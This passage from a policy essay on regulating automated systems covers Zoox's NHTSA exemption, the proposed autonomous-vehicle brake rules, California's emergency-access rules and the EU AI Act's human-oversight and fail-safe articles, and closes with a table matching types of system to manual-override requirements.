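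Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar dispute. It also certified its own vehicle, which has no brake pedal because people are never meant to drive it. NHTSA inspected two of the vehicles and reported several apparent violations in December 2024. Zoox then applied for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles. NHTSA granted it in August 2025 on the condition that Zoox remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all the standards.

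That month, Zoox also applied to use the vehicles commercially. Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) describes the legal test Zoox chose, which requires that the vehicle be at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards and that the exemption be in the public interest. NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicles from parts of eight standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, and Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them a year.

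The exemption has conditions directly relevant to fleet failures. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reports that Zoox must tell NHTSA about crashes and inappropriate stops on roads, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where it operates. NHTSA can change the conditions or withdraw the exemption.

The limit on numbers also works like a crude staged rollout, because at most 5,000 exempted vehicles could share an undiscovered defect by the end of the two years. A manufacturer that certifies its own car has no such limit. Zoox had already recalled its whole fleet in July because the software might not detect heavy smoke, a kind of defect that would be harder to deal with in a fleet of a million than in one of 105.

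### Federal rules are changing

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that people will never drive. The existing rules would still apply to cars that keep manual controls. The agency later extended the comment period by 30 days. The current standard applies until a final rule takes effect, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

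The proposal keeps some useful protections. Crowell & Moring explain that the braking system would have to be on board, so a manufacturer could not rely only on commands from outside the vehicle. The parking brake would have to hold the car on a 20% slope for five minutes mechanically, without electric power. The car would also have to stop within the same distance as before.

But the test would measure that distance from the moment the driving system sends the electronic command. It would show that the brakes work when they receive the command, but not whether anything would stop the car if the system failed to send it. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* that it is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real traffic.

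Those requirements may take years. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million research partnership to speed them up. The agency is also revising its guidance on remote assistance and emergency responders and working on other standards that assume a driver, including those for mirrors and stability control. In October, it proposed further equipment rules for vehicles driven only by automation, including cyan lights (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

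The pedal requirement could therefore disappear before the federal government has a standard for the driving system that replaces the driver. Keeping the pedal would not make up for the missing standard, since nobody would be there to press it. A better interim rule would require manufacturers to show what stops the vehicle when the driving computer fails, and how a crew can then move it. NHTSA could already make this a condition of an exemption.

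### Access for emergency crews in California

California's rules deal more directly with vehicles that are in the way. Companies must give emergency services a plan explaining how to tell whether a driverless vehicle is in automated mode, how to disengage that mode and how to remove the vehicle from the road.

Since July 2026, state law has also required a dedicated phone line for emergency services and a two-way voice link in each vehicle, so that a firefighter beside it can speak to a remote operator. Emergency officials can mark out an area electronically, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Regulations that the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026 give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency services and also cover emergency crews' access to manual overrides.

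The 30-second limit addresses the long waits on Waymo's emergency line during the San Francisco blackout. CBT News' *Waymo to update robotaxi software after San Francisco power outage* reports that in the days after the blackout, the department was already discussing emergency response with operators and developing rules for remote staff.

However, the phone line, the voice link and the marked area all depend on a connection to the company, so they might not work if its network or server failed. If the car also has no steering wheel, the crew needs another way to release the brakes and steer on the spot, or equipment to drag the car aside.

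### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for human control, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring or credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply or in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

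Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The word "may" means the Act does not require every high-risk system to have a backup.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

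Even then, these duties mostly don't apply to robotaxis and airliners, which are covered by separate EU laws on vehicles and aviation. The European Commission must still take Articles 14 and 15 of the Act into account when it writes new rules under those laws. China's new vehicle standard is more specific and requires a Level 4 car to reach a place where it does not obstruct traffic.

The Act also does not define a safe state or specify how quickly the system must reach one. It does not expressly require the stop button to be independent of the software it stops. One trained supervisor might satisfy Article 14 for a single system but be overwhelmed if a thousand copies fail together, and the Act sets no staffing level for that situation. It does not require an organisation to be able to continue its work by hand after stopping the system.

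### Which systems need which controls

A rule requiring every automated system to have a manual override would be too weak for some systems and harmful for others. The right requirement depends mainly on whether the system can stop safely, how quickly a failure would cause harm, and whether trained people are available.

| System | Is there a safe stop? | How fast can harm come? | Are trained people at hand? | Most useful requirement |
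|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle | Usually, if it can get out of the traffic | In a second while moving, or over minutes when it blocks a road | Not on board, and perhaps 15 minutes away | Independent automatic stopping, doors that open without power, and a local way for crews to move the vehicle |
| Airliner | Only on the ground | In seconds near the ground, usually more slowly at altitude | Yes, two pilots | Full manual control that ordinary crews can use, with regular practice |
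| Nuclear power plant | Yes, but the core still needs cooling after shutdown | Over minutes to hours | Yes, day and night | Manual shutdown and cooling controls, with independent instruments |
| Office software | Usually | Over hours or days, but sooner in a hospital or control room | Often, though they may have forgotten the manual work | Offline records and a practised way to continue essential work |

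The case for compulsory manual control is strongest for airliners and power plants, because both have trained people on duty and neither can be switched off and left. Aviation rules already require a control within each pilot's reach that quickly disconnects the autopilot. The 737 MAX crashes show that regulators also have to check whether pilots can fly the aircraft in the condition the automation leaves it in.

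The case for requiring driverless vehicles to have a steering wheel that passengers can use during a trip is weak, but there is a much better case for requiring a manual way to move a stopped vehicle. This is particularly true for large fleets in dense cities, where a server outage could leave hundreds of cars in the road. A manufacturer should be free to provide something other than a wheel and pedals if it can show that a crew can clear the vehicle just as quickly with the network and the driving computer switched off.

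Most office software needs no special override, because people can close the program, but they do need another way to do the urgent part of its work. A hospital might keep an up-to-date list of patients and their medicines on a computer off the main network, and have each ward work from it for an hour twice a year. A backup like this would be a waste of money for a program that schedules meeting rooms.
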